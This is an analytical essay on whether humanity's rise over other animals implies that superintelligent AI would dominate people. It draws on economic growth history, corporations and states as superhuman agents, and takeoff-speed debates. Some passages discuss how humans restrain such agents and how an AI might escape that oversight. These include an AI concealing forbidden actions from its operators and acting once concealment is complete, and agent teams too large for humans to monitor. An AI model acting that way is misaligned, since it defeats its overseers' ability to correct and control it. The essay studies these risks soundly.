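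The world's energy supply reached 600 exajoules (600 quintillion joules) in 2025, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. That is six times the supply in the early 1950s. Four million foragers who ate as much as people do now would have got about 0.015 exajoules a year from food. If their fires released twice that amount, humanity now uses about 13,000 times as much energy as they did, and six or seven times as much per person.

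Nobody recorded output in 10,000 BC, so De Long had to infer it. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with $1,165 more in output per head. He assumed the same relation held earlier and used population growth to estimate income. His reasoning is Malthusian. When farming improved, more children survived, and the population grew until people were again living close to subsistence. Skeletons provide some independent support for this. Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), an expanded reprint of De Long's paper, puts the average height of men in pre-industrial farming societies at about 63 inches, compared with 69 inches both before agriculture and today.

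The population figures are largely guesses. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, found that the standard series borrow heavily from one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. McEvedy and Jones, whose series is one of the most widely used, estimated the human population before 10,000 BC partly from how densely gorillas live today. Such data are too poor for fine comparisons between centuries, but the counterexample doesn't depend on those. If there were ten times as many people in 10,000 BC as De Long assumed, output would still have grown almost 3,000-fold.

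### The argument from growth

The argument against the animal comparison has five steps.

1. Early humans were far more capable than other apes, and they also had much better brains.
2. Present-day humans are far more capable than early humans, by a margin at least as striking, but their brains are hardly better.
3. A large gap in capability is therefore poor evidence of a large gap in individual intelligence.
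4. The gap between chimpanzees and present-day humans includes the growth described in step 2, so it exaggerates what better brains achieved.
5. A machine with a much better mind might therefore not gain a comparable lead in capability.

Step 2 compares two very different gaps, but both can be roughly quantified. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates that the human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million during some two million years of hunting and gathering. Brains also grew a good deal in that time. If people lived near subsistence throughout, output grew about as fast as population, or 400-fold. Output has since grown 28,000-fold, with no further growth in brains. Vinding even says that the leap in technology came between early humans and today's humans, not between chimpanzees and early humans.

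Steps 3 and 4 are hard to dispute. Someone who knew only what ancient foragers and modern engineers could build might well conclude that the two were different species. Step 5 is weaker than it looks, because it removes one reason to expect an enormous gain in capability from a better mind without giving any reason to expect a small one.

### What constant brains can show

Chimpanzees have had no economic growth over the same 12,000 years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, writes that growth seems to have had to wait for a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. Farming and steam engines came from minds that could learn a technique, keep it and improve it. Human brains could have been necessary for growth even though they didn't change while it happened, just as a stove needs oxygen to burn even though the oxygen in the kitchen hardly changes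 when someone lights it.

We also can't learn from the growth record what better brains would have added. A farmer who spreads the same amount of fertiliser on every field for twenty years may learn from his harvest records how rain and seed affect his crops, but not what twice as much fertiliser would do. He would need fields that got different amounts. There is no historical case in which we can compare a society of ordinary people with an otherwise identical one whose members were all far more intelligent.

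Individuals have not stayed the same in every respect. Vinding distinguishes cognitive talents, which have changed little, from cognitive abilities, which also depend on what a person has learned. Someone who has learned to read and do algebra can solve problems alone that an equally talented forager could not. Childhood malnutrition severe enough to make a farmer six inches shorter may also have harmed his brain, so some of the economic growth since 1800 may have come from individuals who were more intelligent. But better nutrition can't explain the gap between foragers and present-day people, because men were about as tall before agriculture as they are now.

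A bigger problem for the counterexample is that the total amount of thinking grew, because there are now about 2,000 times as many human minds as in 10,000 BC. Once one person invents something, everyone else can copy it. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of growth, more people have more ideas, and better ideas about farming feed more people. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the population, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. De Long reports that Kremer's population figures roughly follow this pattern until 1950. Kremer also found that, among societies long cut off from one another, those that started with more people had made more technical progress.

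Total cognition therefore grew along with the economy, even though individual brains did not improve. Vinding can accept this, since his point is that the achievement was collective. But if two thousand times as many ordinary minds transformed the planet, machines no cleverer than people might do so too, provided there were enough of them. They would form what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, whereas the animal comparison is about a superior individual mind. The history of growth gives much more reason to doubt that comparison than to doubt that AI will bring enormous change.

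### Two definitions and two models

Vinding thinks that disputes about AI and growth often depend on which of two meanings of "intelligence" people use. One is an individual's cognitive abilities, which IQ tests try to measure. The other is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Sending a spacecraft to the moon takes cognitive abilities, but it also takes rocket fuel, launch pads and thousands of suppliers. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding warns against switching between the two meanings. A writer may define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, then imagine a machine with greater cognitive abilities and conclude that it would be better at achieving every goal.

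Vinding asks what would happen if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster, and power stations would produce no more electricity. People might improve both sooner, but Vinding says that most engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. Efficiency could double fewer than three times from 15%, and little more than once from 40%.

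Limits on efficiency restrict improvements to a given kind of machine more than they restrict what people can achieve. Video calls replace many business flights and use a tiny fraction of the energy. Limits on jet engine efficiency didn't prevent this. More intelligent people might find many such substitutes. They could also build more power plants, though Vinding replies that they would have to build them with the equipment and energy they already had.

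Vinding describes two simplified models of growth at opposite ends of a spectrum. In the first, human thinking is by far the main bottleneck. Once machines surpass people in enough cognitive abilities, the bottleneck disappears and the economy may double in months or weeks. He places Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom near this end. In the second, thinking is one important input among others, such as mines, scientific instruments and energy. The latest tools have always helped to build the next ones, so growth continues at roughly its present pace even as machines overtake people at one task after another. Vinding favours the second model and gives a less than 20% chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year.

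A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose that making anything takes a fixed mix of tasks, and that machines begin to do a share *s* of the work instantly and for free. If everyone moves to the tasks that remain, then:

output afterwards / output before = 1 / (1 − *s*)

Output doubles if machines take over half the work, rises tenfold if they take over 90%, and rises a hundredfold at 99%. The cognition model implies that better thinking could speed up nearly everything, so that *s*, the share of work machines take over, comes close to 1. On the other model, a good deal of digging, building, testing and waiting would remain. Vinding argues that even a million times as many agents working on better software would soon run short of hardware and energy. But a good enough designer can sometimes raise *s* by removing a slow step altogether, and *s* can include physical work if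 machines can also run robots.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson shares some of Vinding's doubts about a single machine that races ahead of everyone, but he thinks machine intelligence could make the whole economy grow far faster. He starts by describing history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time, and fits this description to De Long's long-run data in two ways. One adds the modes together, as if the old and new economies grew side by side. The other, which he prefers, allows a newer mode to compete with an older one or help it grow.

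| What grew | Doubling time, modes added | Doubling time, modes interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Hunting economy | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming economy | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industrial economy | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The figure for brains comes from fossils, not from the fit to economic data. The 6.3 years is the doubling time that industrial growth was approaching, since Hanson thought the change from farming to industry was still under way. If the next mode sped up growth by as large a factor as earlier modes did, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later version of his forecast, in IEEE Spectrum, growth speeds up by a factor of 60 to 250 and the doubling time falls from 15 years to between a week and a month. Those new doubling times are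 too short, since dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

Recent growth has already contradicted part of Hanson's fit. In the version he prefers, the industrial mode was due to overtake the older one in 2020. His formula implies that the world economy would then be growing by about 5.7% a year and still accelerating, but actual growth in the 2010s was about 3%. The forecast always had little evidence behind it, with only two changes of economic mode to learn from and poor data on both. A growth modeller who commented on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the data so bad that elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal debate. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because most people who hear it will be dead before anyone can check it.

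Hanson's economic explanation is stronger than his extrapolation. Improving one sector can't transform growth, because farming, mining, energy and construction are each a small part of a rich economy. Even a machine that made factories almost free would affect only manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of American output when he wrote in 2008. Labour has a larger effect, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. In a standard model with those shares, doubling all the equipment raises output by only 26%, because there are no more people to use it, while doubling the workers as well doubles output.

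A factory can build a machine in weeks, but raising and training a worker takes twenty years. If machines could do the worker's job, the economy could expand both labor and capital as fast as factories can build machines. Hanson adds that computer prices have long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, and that computers would improve faster still if more people used them. Machines that do most mental tasks as well as people do would be enough for this growth, even if none were more intelligent than a person.

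Hanson also expects the gains to spread. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he observes that farming and industry produced much less inequality between competitors than some earlier innovations in the history of life, mainly because information leaked between them. His example from computing is Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding within a few years and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson argues that this is because useful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that farming sets too low a standard and that the right precedent for machine intelligence is the arrival of human brains. The growth record can't settle that dispute,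 because it begins after those brains had evolved.

Energy is a more immediate difficulty for a doubling time of weeks. According to Rice University, the world economy grew fourteenfold over roughly the past 75 years while energy use grew sixfold, so output per unit of energy rose only about 2.3-fold. If the economy doubled every month and energy use kept pace, after about 13 months it would use as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Much faster growth could still go on for a while, and Hanson's earlier economic modes lasted only seven to ten doublings each. But for growth to continue at that speed for more than about a year, it would have to come mostly from goods that take very little energy, or the economy would have to expand beyond the Earth.

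### Slowing growth while AI spreads

Vinding's main evidence against the cognition model in 2022 was that economic growth had slowed. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year on average in the 1960s but by only about 3% in the 2010s. It had doubled roughly three times since 1960, and in De Long's figures, growth was faster at the end of every earlier run of three doublings than at the start. Computers had meanwhile become vastly better than people at arithmetic and data storage. Vinding argued that if thinking was the main bottleneck, growth should have been rising.

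Economic growth had still not accelerated sharply in 2025. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* describes the global expansion as robust but slightly slower than in 2024, and reports that energy demand rose by 1.3%, down from 2% the year before. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) gives a somewhat higher but still modest figure of 1.7% for growth in total energy supply.

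Vinding also made a less accurate forecast in 2023, that progress in large AI models would probably slow within a few years because of rising costs, limited memory and a shortage of training data. But Epoch AI's index shows that progress sped up from 2024, while the world economy did not. This is better evidence that growth has many bottlenecks than slow growth alone would be, because it shows that rapid progress in machine cognition need not quickly raise economic growth.

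But both models predict modest growth while machines do only part of the work. If AI came to do 20% of all work over ten years, the formula above would give a total gain of 25%, or an extra 2.3 percentage points of growth a year. Going from 50% to 90% would multiply output by five. Hanson compares the advance of machines to a rising sea that covers the tasks they do best. For a long time it floods only the shore, and then a small further rise covers a wide plateau of jobs. The figures for 2025 are evidence against the expectation that AI would have transformed the economy by then, but they can't show what will happen if machines become able to do that wide range of jobs.

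Economic growth has also slowed partly because population growth has slowed, which supports the cognition model. Population growth peaked at 2.2% a year in 1962 and 1963, according to Our World in Data, and has since halved. That fall of about one percentage point accounts for roughly half of the two-point fall in economic growth. Kremer's loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to more minds. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* suggests that this might change if machines could substitute for human labour. Vinding accepts that population is part of the explanation but thinks that some opportunities for growth have also run out.

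The same record shows growth speeding up over 7,000 years and slowing over the last sixty. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreement over whether AI will transform society depends more on such choices of time frame, and on beliefs about how technology develops, than on technical knowledge of AI. That is true of the present dispute, but it could change. If machines come to do nearly all paid work, including physical work, and output per hour still grows by only about 2% a year, the cognition model will be very hard to defend.

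## Firms and states as agents more capable than any person

Boeing can design a modern airliner, which no single engineer could do, and it can still do so after any one of its engineers retires. Much of the economic growth of the last two centuries came through organisations of this kind. Critics of the animal comparison can use them as a second counterexample, because people have lived for centuries beside agents far more capable than any individual without ending up in the position of gorillas.

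### The claim that superhuman agents already exist

In *Emergences*, the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2019) counts corporations and nation states as intelligences that already have goals of their own. He thinks they are much more powerful than people in some respects and much weaker in others. A large company can keep track of every bill that passes through Congress, for example, which no person can do, and this helps it influence legislation. Hillis argues that a corporation doesn't end up doing exactly what its founders, shareholders, employees or customers want. Conspiracy groups flourished on Facebook because of its business model, though no one at the company had decided to promote them. A simpler sign that a company is a separate agent from its founders is that Apple pushed out its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985.

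The science-fiction writer Charles Stross made a similar claim in a talk in December 2017. According to Boing Boing (2017), he called corporations "slow AIs", machines that people built to pursue one kind of growth above any moral consideration. Boucher's *Notes from Charles Stross, “Dude, you broke the future,” talk* records that Stross dated the development of AI to some time between 1553 and 1844. The political theorist David Runciman also treats corporations, states and AIs as members of one series in *The Handover* (2023), a book about how people gave them control.

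Hillis and Stross meant this claim as a warning, but it can also reassure. The psychologist Alison Gopnik replied to Hillis that people became healthier and had fewer accidents after such bodies appeared. Hillis himself had written in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015) that organisations still serve people, if imperfectly, and that humanity could not feed itself without them. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that a world with machine-run corporations wouldn't be very different for people, except that goods would be better and cheaper. A person can take a job with a logging company, read its accounts or sue it, but a gorilla whose forest the company is clearing cannot.

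The researcher Katja Grace has argued that the record of corporations is a reason to doubt the basic case for AI risk. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that she should have looked at governments instead, because those of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and the most powerful organisations should pose the largest risks. This correction is fair, since any judgement about how safe institutions have been should include the tens of millions of people whom governments killed in the twentieth century, many of them their own citizens.

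The comparison also can't show that superintelligent machines will never exist. The writer Ted Chiang suggested that Silicon Valley's fear of AI really reflected its own unrestrained capitalism. Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, replied that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that there will never be fusion power. Several of his readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was mainly criticising capitalism. Alexander's objection doesn't affect the more modest argument that, since people live beside highly capable institutions, it is worth asking what makes this possible and whether the same things would work with a machine.

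### How people restrain an institution

Hillis doubts that individuals can control institutions at all. He appeals to a law formulated by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, which he states as the rule that a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls. A more exact version starts with a system that *D* different disturbances can strike and a controller that has *R* possible responses. If any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, then however well the controller chooses:

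number of different outcomes ≥ *D* / *R*

With 12 disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes remain possible. By this measure, a shareholder cannot steer everything Google does. But the measure assumes that the same response leads to different outcomes for different disturbances, which is not true of the crudest responses. When a court dissolves a company, the company ceases to exist, whatever it was doing at the time. People can therefore stop an institution even if they cannot steer it in detail.

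People can predict a firm or state largely because it publishes its rules. A taxpayer can work out her bill without understanding the tax office, because the clerks apply the published rates. Hillis notes that software has made companies stick to their policies more strictly, because an employee who finds a policy senseless or unkind often can't override it. Developers can also publish rules for an AI model, but its goals come from training, which may not have instilled those rules. But developers can test copies of a model in thousands of invented situations, which no one can do with a foreign government.

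An institution also has to act through people. A company that planned to poison a city would need chemists, drivers and accountants, and any of them could refuse or call the police. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* notes that even tobacco companies consist of humans who might balk at being turned into paperclips, as humanity is in a well-known thought experiment about a machine with a trivial goal. Customers can also stop buying. Vinding quotes Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which uses its own faster chips to design the next generation but has grown more slowly as it got larger. Vinding adds that even such a company is a tiny part of the world economy and depends entirely on the rest of it. At first, people could likewise refuse to supply a machine with the electricity, repairs and new chips it needed. But the machine would have no employees with consciences, and it would need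 outsiders less as robots took over more jobs.

Courts restrain institutions mainly by threatening the individuals who run them. Arbital describes a hypothetical corporation that assassinates a rival's chief executive. The corporation might benefit, but the managers who took the greatest legal risks would get only some of the gains. A judge can't send a machine to prison, but could fine its owner or order the owner to switch it off. That order would work as long as the owner was able to obey it.

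Companies are restrained by rivals of their own size and by governments. This restraint is imperfect even among humans, since two large competitors may cooperate against their customers, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked in the discussion with Hillis. How well machines restrained one another would depend on how evenly matched they were. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI project that is two months ahead of its nearest rival. If the leading machine could do research thirty times as fast as people, it could do five years of human work in those two months. A company rarely gets that far ahead by thinking faster, because its competitors' employees have the same kind of brain.

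Slowness may be the most underrated restraint on large organisations. Robert Miles, in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, distinguishes how much work a system completes in a given time from how long it takes to complete any one piece. A lorry full of hard disks delivers an enormous amount of data per day, but the first byte arrives hours after it sets off. Similarly, a large company does far more thinking than a person but may take weeks to make a simple decision, so even governments can sometimes keep up. Software could be fast in both respects, though some delays would remain. A machine that needed a new power station would have to wait for somebody to build it, and regulators could use that time to object.

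### The East India Company

These restraints can all fail at once. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. It later acquired an army, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. A company with shareholders in London now governed some 20 million people. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of the population, but the Company collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768.

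Letters between London and Calcutta took about six months each way, so the Company's men in India could act long before anyone at home objected. Many of them grew rich by trading on their own account and had little reason to refuse orders or report abuses. Customers in Britain bought the Company's tea and cloth and seldom heard from Bengal's farmers. The Company's charter kept British competitors out. The farmers could not vote for Parliament, and many of the members of Parliament who could have intervened owned Company shares.

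Parliament was able to intervene because the Company ran out of money. The Company asked for a large loan in 1772, and in 1773 Parliament granted one and passed a law to regulate its government of Bengal. An act in 1784 put the Company's political decisions under a government board. The Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a great rebellion and 93 years after the grant of the taxes. The Company ceased to exist in 1874.

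The roboticist Rodney Brooks brought up the Company in the 2019 discussion, and Hillis doubted that it had held together as tightly as a modern corporation. Brooks pointed out that its clerks had learned to write and calculate in a uniform way, so one could replace another anywhere in the business. If Hillis is right, the example is more worrying, because even a loosely coordinated institution could escape control for decades.

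Parliament's experience supports the reassuring argument, since politicians who couldn't have run the Company's trade eventually took the Company over. Bengal's farmers were much closer to the position of gorillas. They were no less intelligent than the Company's clerks, but they couldn't withhold its charter or credit. A machine could leave everyone in the farmers' position if it no longer needed anything that people could refuse to give it.

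### Broad but not deep

Defenders of the animal comparison raise a different objection, that institutions are the wrong kind of superior agent. Institutions resemble Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence, whereas the comparison concerns a mind of higher quality. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. It could have let its best player choose the moves, but it probably wouldn't have played much better than that player and would have lost to the world champion. Designing an airliner is different because thousands of people can work on separate parts. Miles says that such specialisation gives a group a superhuman range of abilities but not a superhuman level of ability.

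AISafety.info gives a similar example in *Are corporations superintelligent*. If ten thousand average physicists had worked together before anyone had thought of general relativity, they would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can test this, but something similar happened in chess.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose their moves by vote. He won after 62 moves and four months. Arbital and Miles both use the result to show that adding people to a group doesn't make its thinking much deeper.

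The voters played better than that summary suggests. Four young players recommended moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a shared record of the possibilities that people had examined. On the tenth move the voters chose a move she had suggested, which had not appeared in any recorded game. Kasparov wrote that he had never put as much effort into another game. Three years earlier, another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters who had no such organisation, so organisation may have helped a great deal.

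Later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn after move 50. On move 54 one of the recommenders, Étienne Bacrot, suggested a queen move that would have kept the draw. The voters instead chose Krush's suggestion to advance a pawn, and that move lost. Someone in the group had found a move that was good enough, but most members couldn't tell it was the right one.

Miles uses a simple model to estimate how much a group gains if it always recognises its best idea. Each person suggests one idea, and the quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best idea improves as the group grows, as follows.

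| People | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 10,000 | 177 |

Miles reports lower averages, about 125 for 100 people and 135 for 1,000, which would fit a standard deviation roughly half as large. Either way, each tenfold increase in people adds less than the one before. An individual whose typical idea scored 200 would usually beat all 10,000. Real groups should do worse than the model, because people tend to think of the same things and may reject the best suggestion. When the program AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016, a commentator thought it was a mistake. Miles argues that a company playing Go would never have chosen that move, even if someone had suggested it.

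This argument is good for problems that someone has to solve in one leap, but weaker where people can build on each other's results. A reader of the AISafety.info article replied that a clever enough organisation of ordinary minds might achieve depth as well as breadth. The classification of finite simple groups offers some support for this. About a hundred mathematicians proved it over several decades, in papers that run to many thousands of pages, and the whole proof was beyond any one of them. Even Einstein relied on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s. Groups of people can therefore reach very distant conclusions, provided that they can find and check every intermediate step.

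### Experiments on group intelligence

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reviews experiments, mostly from before 1960, in which groups usually outperformed individuals. In 1932 Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four. The groups solved them much more often, partly because members caught each other's errors, but nobody solved the last two problems, alone or in a group. These results are roughly what one would expect if a group succeeds whenever at least one member can. Four people who each have a 20% chance of solving a problem will solve it 59% of the time if their attempts are independent, but the group has no chance if none of its members do. In a 1952 experiment based on the game of twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs.

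In the best-known modern study, from 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues compared groups of two to five people, 699 people in all, on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first of the study's two experiments a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation. This factor, the group equivalent of the general factor of intelligence in individuals, was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of the members. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions and took more equal turns in conversation, and when the group included more women.

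Other researchers soon disputed this. Bates and Gupta reported in 2017, from three studies with 312 people, that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and found no support for an effect of turn-taking or the number of women. Credé and Howardson reanalysed published results the same year and found little support for a general factor. In 2021 Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found the factor, and concluded that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' individual skill. The larger sample makes some common factor more credible, but much of the data came from the researchers who had proposed it.

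If Woolley's team is right, better organisation can make up for much of what members lack in individual ability, which supports those who expect institutions to achieve depth, whereas if Bates and Gupta are right, a group's performance remains closely tied to its members' intelligence. But explaining why some groups beat others doesn't show that any group beats its most able member, and none of these small groups resembles a company with thousands of specialists and a century of records.

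### Teams of AI agents

By 2026 companies were running large teams of AI agents, in which some divide up a task, others do the parts and others check the results. Such a team looks more like a firm than the single superior mind of the animal comparison. This supports the critics' view that great capability can come from organisation. People can also apply methods they developed for institutions to these teams, such as keeping records and requiring one agent to approve another's spending.

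On the question of restraint, however, these teams favor the defenders of the comparison. They have no human members who would resist a plan because it would harm them or their families. The members may also be copies of one model. If ten human employees each had an independent 20% chance of reporting a crime, the chance that at least one did would be 89%. If ten copies all reacted the same way, the chance would still be 20%. Real employees influence each other, and copies with different instructions may behave differently, so the true gap is probably smaller. Arbital lists other advantages a machine could have over a corporation, including faster thought and the ability to add perfectly cooperative copies of itself as more computing power becomes available.

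The AI models in a team also aren't always limited to ideas that a person could have had. OpenAI's model, for example, proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a construction that was new even to Moshkovitz. At least in mathematics, a team of such models can sometimes go beyond what the best mathematician at a human research institute could do, which the institute itself can't. The objection that institutions are broad but not deep therefore gives no assurance that teams of machines will have the same limit.

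People may find it easier to follow a team of AI models than a single model, because the team's members have to exchange messages, often in ordinary language. But a thousand agents each writing 100 words a minute would keep 400 people reading nonstop, so in practice their overseers would have to leave most of the reading to other models.

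## Whether the rise of humans implies a sudden rise of machines

AI agents now help build the models that will replace them. According to the suddenness claim, the jump in human capability shows that machine capability could jump too. People can restrain companies and governments partly because these change slowly, and the same methods might fail against a machine whose abilities grew enormously within a week.

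### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky gave a detailed version of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about 6 million years ago, in roughly the last 1% of that time, and only the human line went on to build cities and reactors. Yudkowsky uses this history to reason about the returns to cognition, meaning how much capability each further improvement in a mind adds. The human brain uses about a fifth of an adult's energy at rest. If the returns had been falling steeply, a slightly better brain would soon have added too little capability to make up for the energy it used, and selection would have stopped favouring it. Instead, the brains of human ancestors kept growing for some two million years. He concludes that returns did not fall steeply between chimpanzees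 and humans, so a machine that improves through that range may also gain capability quickly.

In a written discussion from 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagree about what follows from this history. Christiano is an AI researcher who helped pioneer the training of models from human feedback. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so some fairly small change must be enough to turn an animal like a chimpanzee into one that can master many new fields at once. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could later design a nuclear power plant. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

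The human rise was sudden only by the standards of evolution. If brains tripled in size over two million years, or about 80,000 generations, they grew by about 0.0014% per generation, too little to make one generation noticeably cleverer than the last. Further increases in brain size may have stayed as useful as earlier ones because cumulative culture kept giving bigger brains more to learn. That reason does not apply to a machine, which can draw on the whole human record from the start of its training, so culture gives it a high starting point rather than a jump later on.

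### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano replied that evolution favoured chimpanzees that left more offspring, and being slightly better at science or technology would hardly have helped them do so. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees far better at technology, but evolution did not select for them. Once selection began to favour such skills, capability could rise fast because the easy gains were still available. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage and take the easy gains as they find them, so Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to rise fairly steadily.

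On Christiano's account, technology is the wrong measure of how apes' abilities developed, because it could appear suddenly even if the underlying abilities had grown steadily. Similarly, a violinist who picks up a viola for the first time may play it well within weeks. Tests of only her viola playing would show a sudden leap after twenty years of nothing, although her musical skill had grown steadily throughout.

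Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted both halves of this reply. He gave a probability of about 50% to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and 30% to the claim that developers will continually select for whatever makes AI more capable.

His first doubt is about why other animals lack advanced culture. Christiano's reply fits the possibility that culture would have helped them but selection failed to favour it, perhaps because speaking requires a listener and teaching mostly benefits others. Ngo gave this a 45% probability, though he noted that animals have evolved other altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles. He gave 40% to the possibility that culture is of little use until a species is already good at related skills. For example, raising the accuracy of copying from 90% to 95% doubles the expected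 number of times a skill is passed on before someone loses it, and would double the stock of techniques in the earlier calculation. Even a species that evolution had selected for culture throughout would therefore reach a point where small improvements in copying produce large gains in culture, and a machine might too. Ngo gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that culture requires complex skills that take a long time to evolve.

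The steep stretch doesn't have to come at the same point for every skill. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so as copying improves, a species might acquire skills one after another, and its total skill might rise quite smoothly.

Ngo's second doubt is about researchers, who may spend years looking in the wrong direction while computing power becomes cheaper and more plentiful. When they find a simple change that works, they can immediately apply it with far more computing power than they would have had a decade earlier. Even so, Ngo came away from the exercise only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast rise.

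*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an online reply to Christiano, defends the evolutionary evidence differently. Evolution takes small steps, so if it produced a huge change in capability, there must be points where a slightly different design is vastly more capable, whatever the process was selecting for. A developer who deliberately pursues the fastest improvement should be more likely to reach such a point than a process that wanders. A commenter replies that evolution may have started selecting for intelligence late and then made good progress by its own slow standards, which requires no such points. The essay treats the evidence as weak, which seems right because we have only one case and do not know how many species came close.

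### Precursors with little effect

Yudkowsky responds that Christiano argues from ignorance, reasoning that because evolution worked differently from AI developers, we should fall back on the assumption that progress is smooth. Yudkowsky says the human case still gives some information about possible minds, because it proves that a small addition to a design can make it much more general, even when nothing was selecting for generality.

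He also denies that a system with 95% of the technology should have even a tenth of the effect. He argues that no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas now has a tenth of Amazon's value, and that no other primate can drive a car with only ten times as many accidents as a person. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one, but it produced no useful power.

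Some of his examples concern what an AI would do rather than how capable it is. An AI that wants something its operators would forbid, and can conceal only 95% of what it is doing, has good reason to behave well, because the operators would probably notice the other 5%. If it could conceal everything, it might act at once. A slight rise in ability would then have changed its behaviour completely. This is a serious reason to expect surprises, but it does not depend on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

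The business examples are less convincing, since Yudkowsky picked cases in which one winner took the market. Solar panels, by contrast, were useful on satellites and at remote sites long before they were cheap enough to power cities. Yudkowsky concedes that some cognitive technologies might develop in this more gradual way. He thinks gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by many small corrections, fits this pattern somewhat better than evolution did, because it produces systems with broad but shallow generality.

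### Learning that died with the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope gave another explanation of the human jump in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behaviour does not. Pope starts from the fact that evolution is much slower than learning, because a genome changes once a generation while a brain learns all the time. A brain that adjusted itself ten times a second for 25 years would make nearly 8 billion adjustments in the time evolution took one step.

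For most of the history of life, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once cumulative culture preserved a good part of that learning, capability could grow at the speed of learning instead of the speed of evolution. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable untapped gain. Training changes the network's own connections, which engineers can save and copy, and the first language models already learned from accumulated human writing.

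Experiments in 2024 showed that chimpanzees and bumblebees can also learn from each other, so human ancestors must have expanded an ability that already existed. This barely weakens Pope's argument, because expanding the ability could produce the same gain. A better objection is that AI systems still lose some of what they work out. A model that finds a clever method in one conversation usually can't remember it in the next. If it could keep useful lessons from millions of conversations, it might improve quickly. But developers already recover some of this learning by training models on their own successful solutions, and they can do this a little more with each new model.

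Pope conceded that AI might still improve very fast if it did AI research itself or deliberately sought out training data that gave it new abilities, though neither possibility depends on the human precedent.

### Predictions and the record so far

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output would have to grow about 19% a year for those four years, so people would see AI transform the economy before the most extreme growth began. Yudkowsky expects output to stay close to its usual trend until a machine abruptly kills everyone. He argues that regulation and slow adoption limit the effects of weaker systems. His example is vaccines, which scientists could already design in a day but which took far longer to approve and distribute.

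World output grew about 3% a year in the early 2020s, a rate at which it doubles in 23 years. The four-year doubling that Christiano expects has not begun, and Yudkowsky also expects ordinary growth up to the end, so the economic record does not yet show which of them is right.

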